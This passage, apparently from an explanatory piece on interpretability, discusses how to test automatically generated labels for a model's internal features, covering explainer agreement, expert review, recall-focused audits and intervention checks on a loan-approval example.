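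Agreement can also influence the people who are supposed to check it. For one feature, the explainers agreed on the label "missing". One expert read this label before looking at the exemplars, searched for the word, found few matches and rejected the label. The expert later accepted it after noticing phrases like "citation omitted". The two experts who formed their own idea first did not have this trouble. The case study measured how well people and the classifier sorted features, not how often the explainers were right when they agreed, so it gives no estimate of *e*. Researchers could estimate *e* on artificial parts like FIND's.

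Agreement between explainers would be better evidence for a label if they worked from different examples. One could be given examples from web pages, another examples from conversations, and a third examples that activate the part less strongly. If they still agreed, a shared set of misleading examples could not be the reason. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because each explainer may have found a different meaning of a polysemantic part.

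### Tests for each purpose

An auditor looking for failures can tolerate some false alarms but needs high recall, or the search may miss the part that matters. At the bank, the auditor could take applications that differ only in the neighbourhood, record which parts respond to the change, and count how many of those parts a search of the labels finds. The applications should come from a different source than the exemplars and include rare cases, because an average over ordinary applications would hide a fault that affects one district.

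A developer who plans to intervene on a part must be able to predict from its label how the output will change. The developer should write down the expected effect before switching the part off or steering with it, then compare the result with the effects of doing the same to random parts and to parts whose activations track the relevant words. Recall matters here too, because a part labelled "neighbourhood names" might also respond to employers' names. Switching it off would then change how the model treats employers, so the developer should also test applications where nothing ought to change.

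To explain why a model refused a loan, several labels must all be right for that application. One test is to replace the activations of all the parts in the explanation with activations simulated from their labels, and see whether the model still refuses the loan. The researcher should then repeat the test with the labels shuffled among the parts. If the model refuses the loan either way, the first result is not evidence for the labels. If it refuses only when the labels are on their original parts, the next step is to change one fact in the application, use the labels and the connections between the parts to predict whether the decision will change, and check the prediction.
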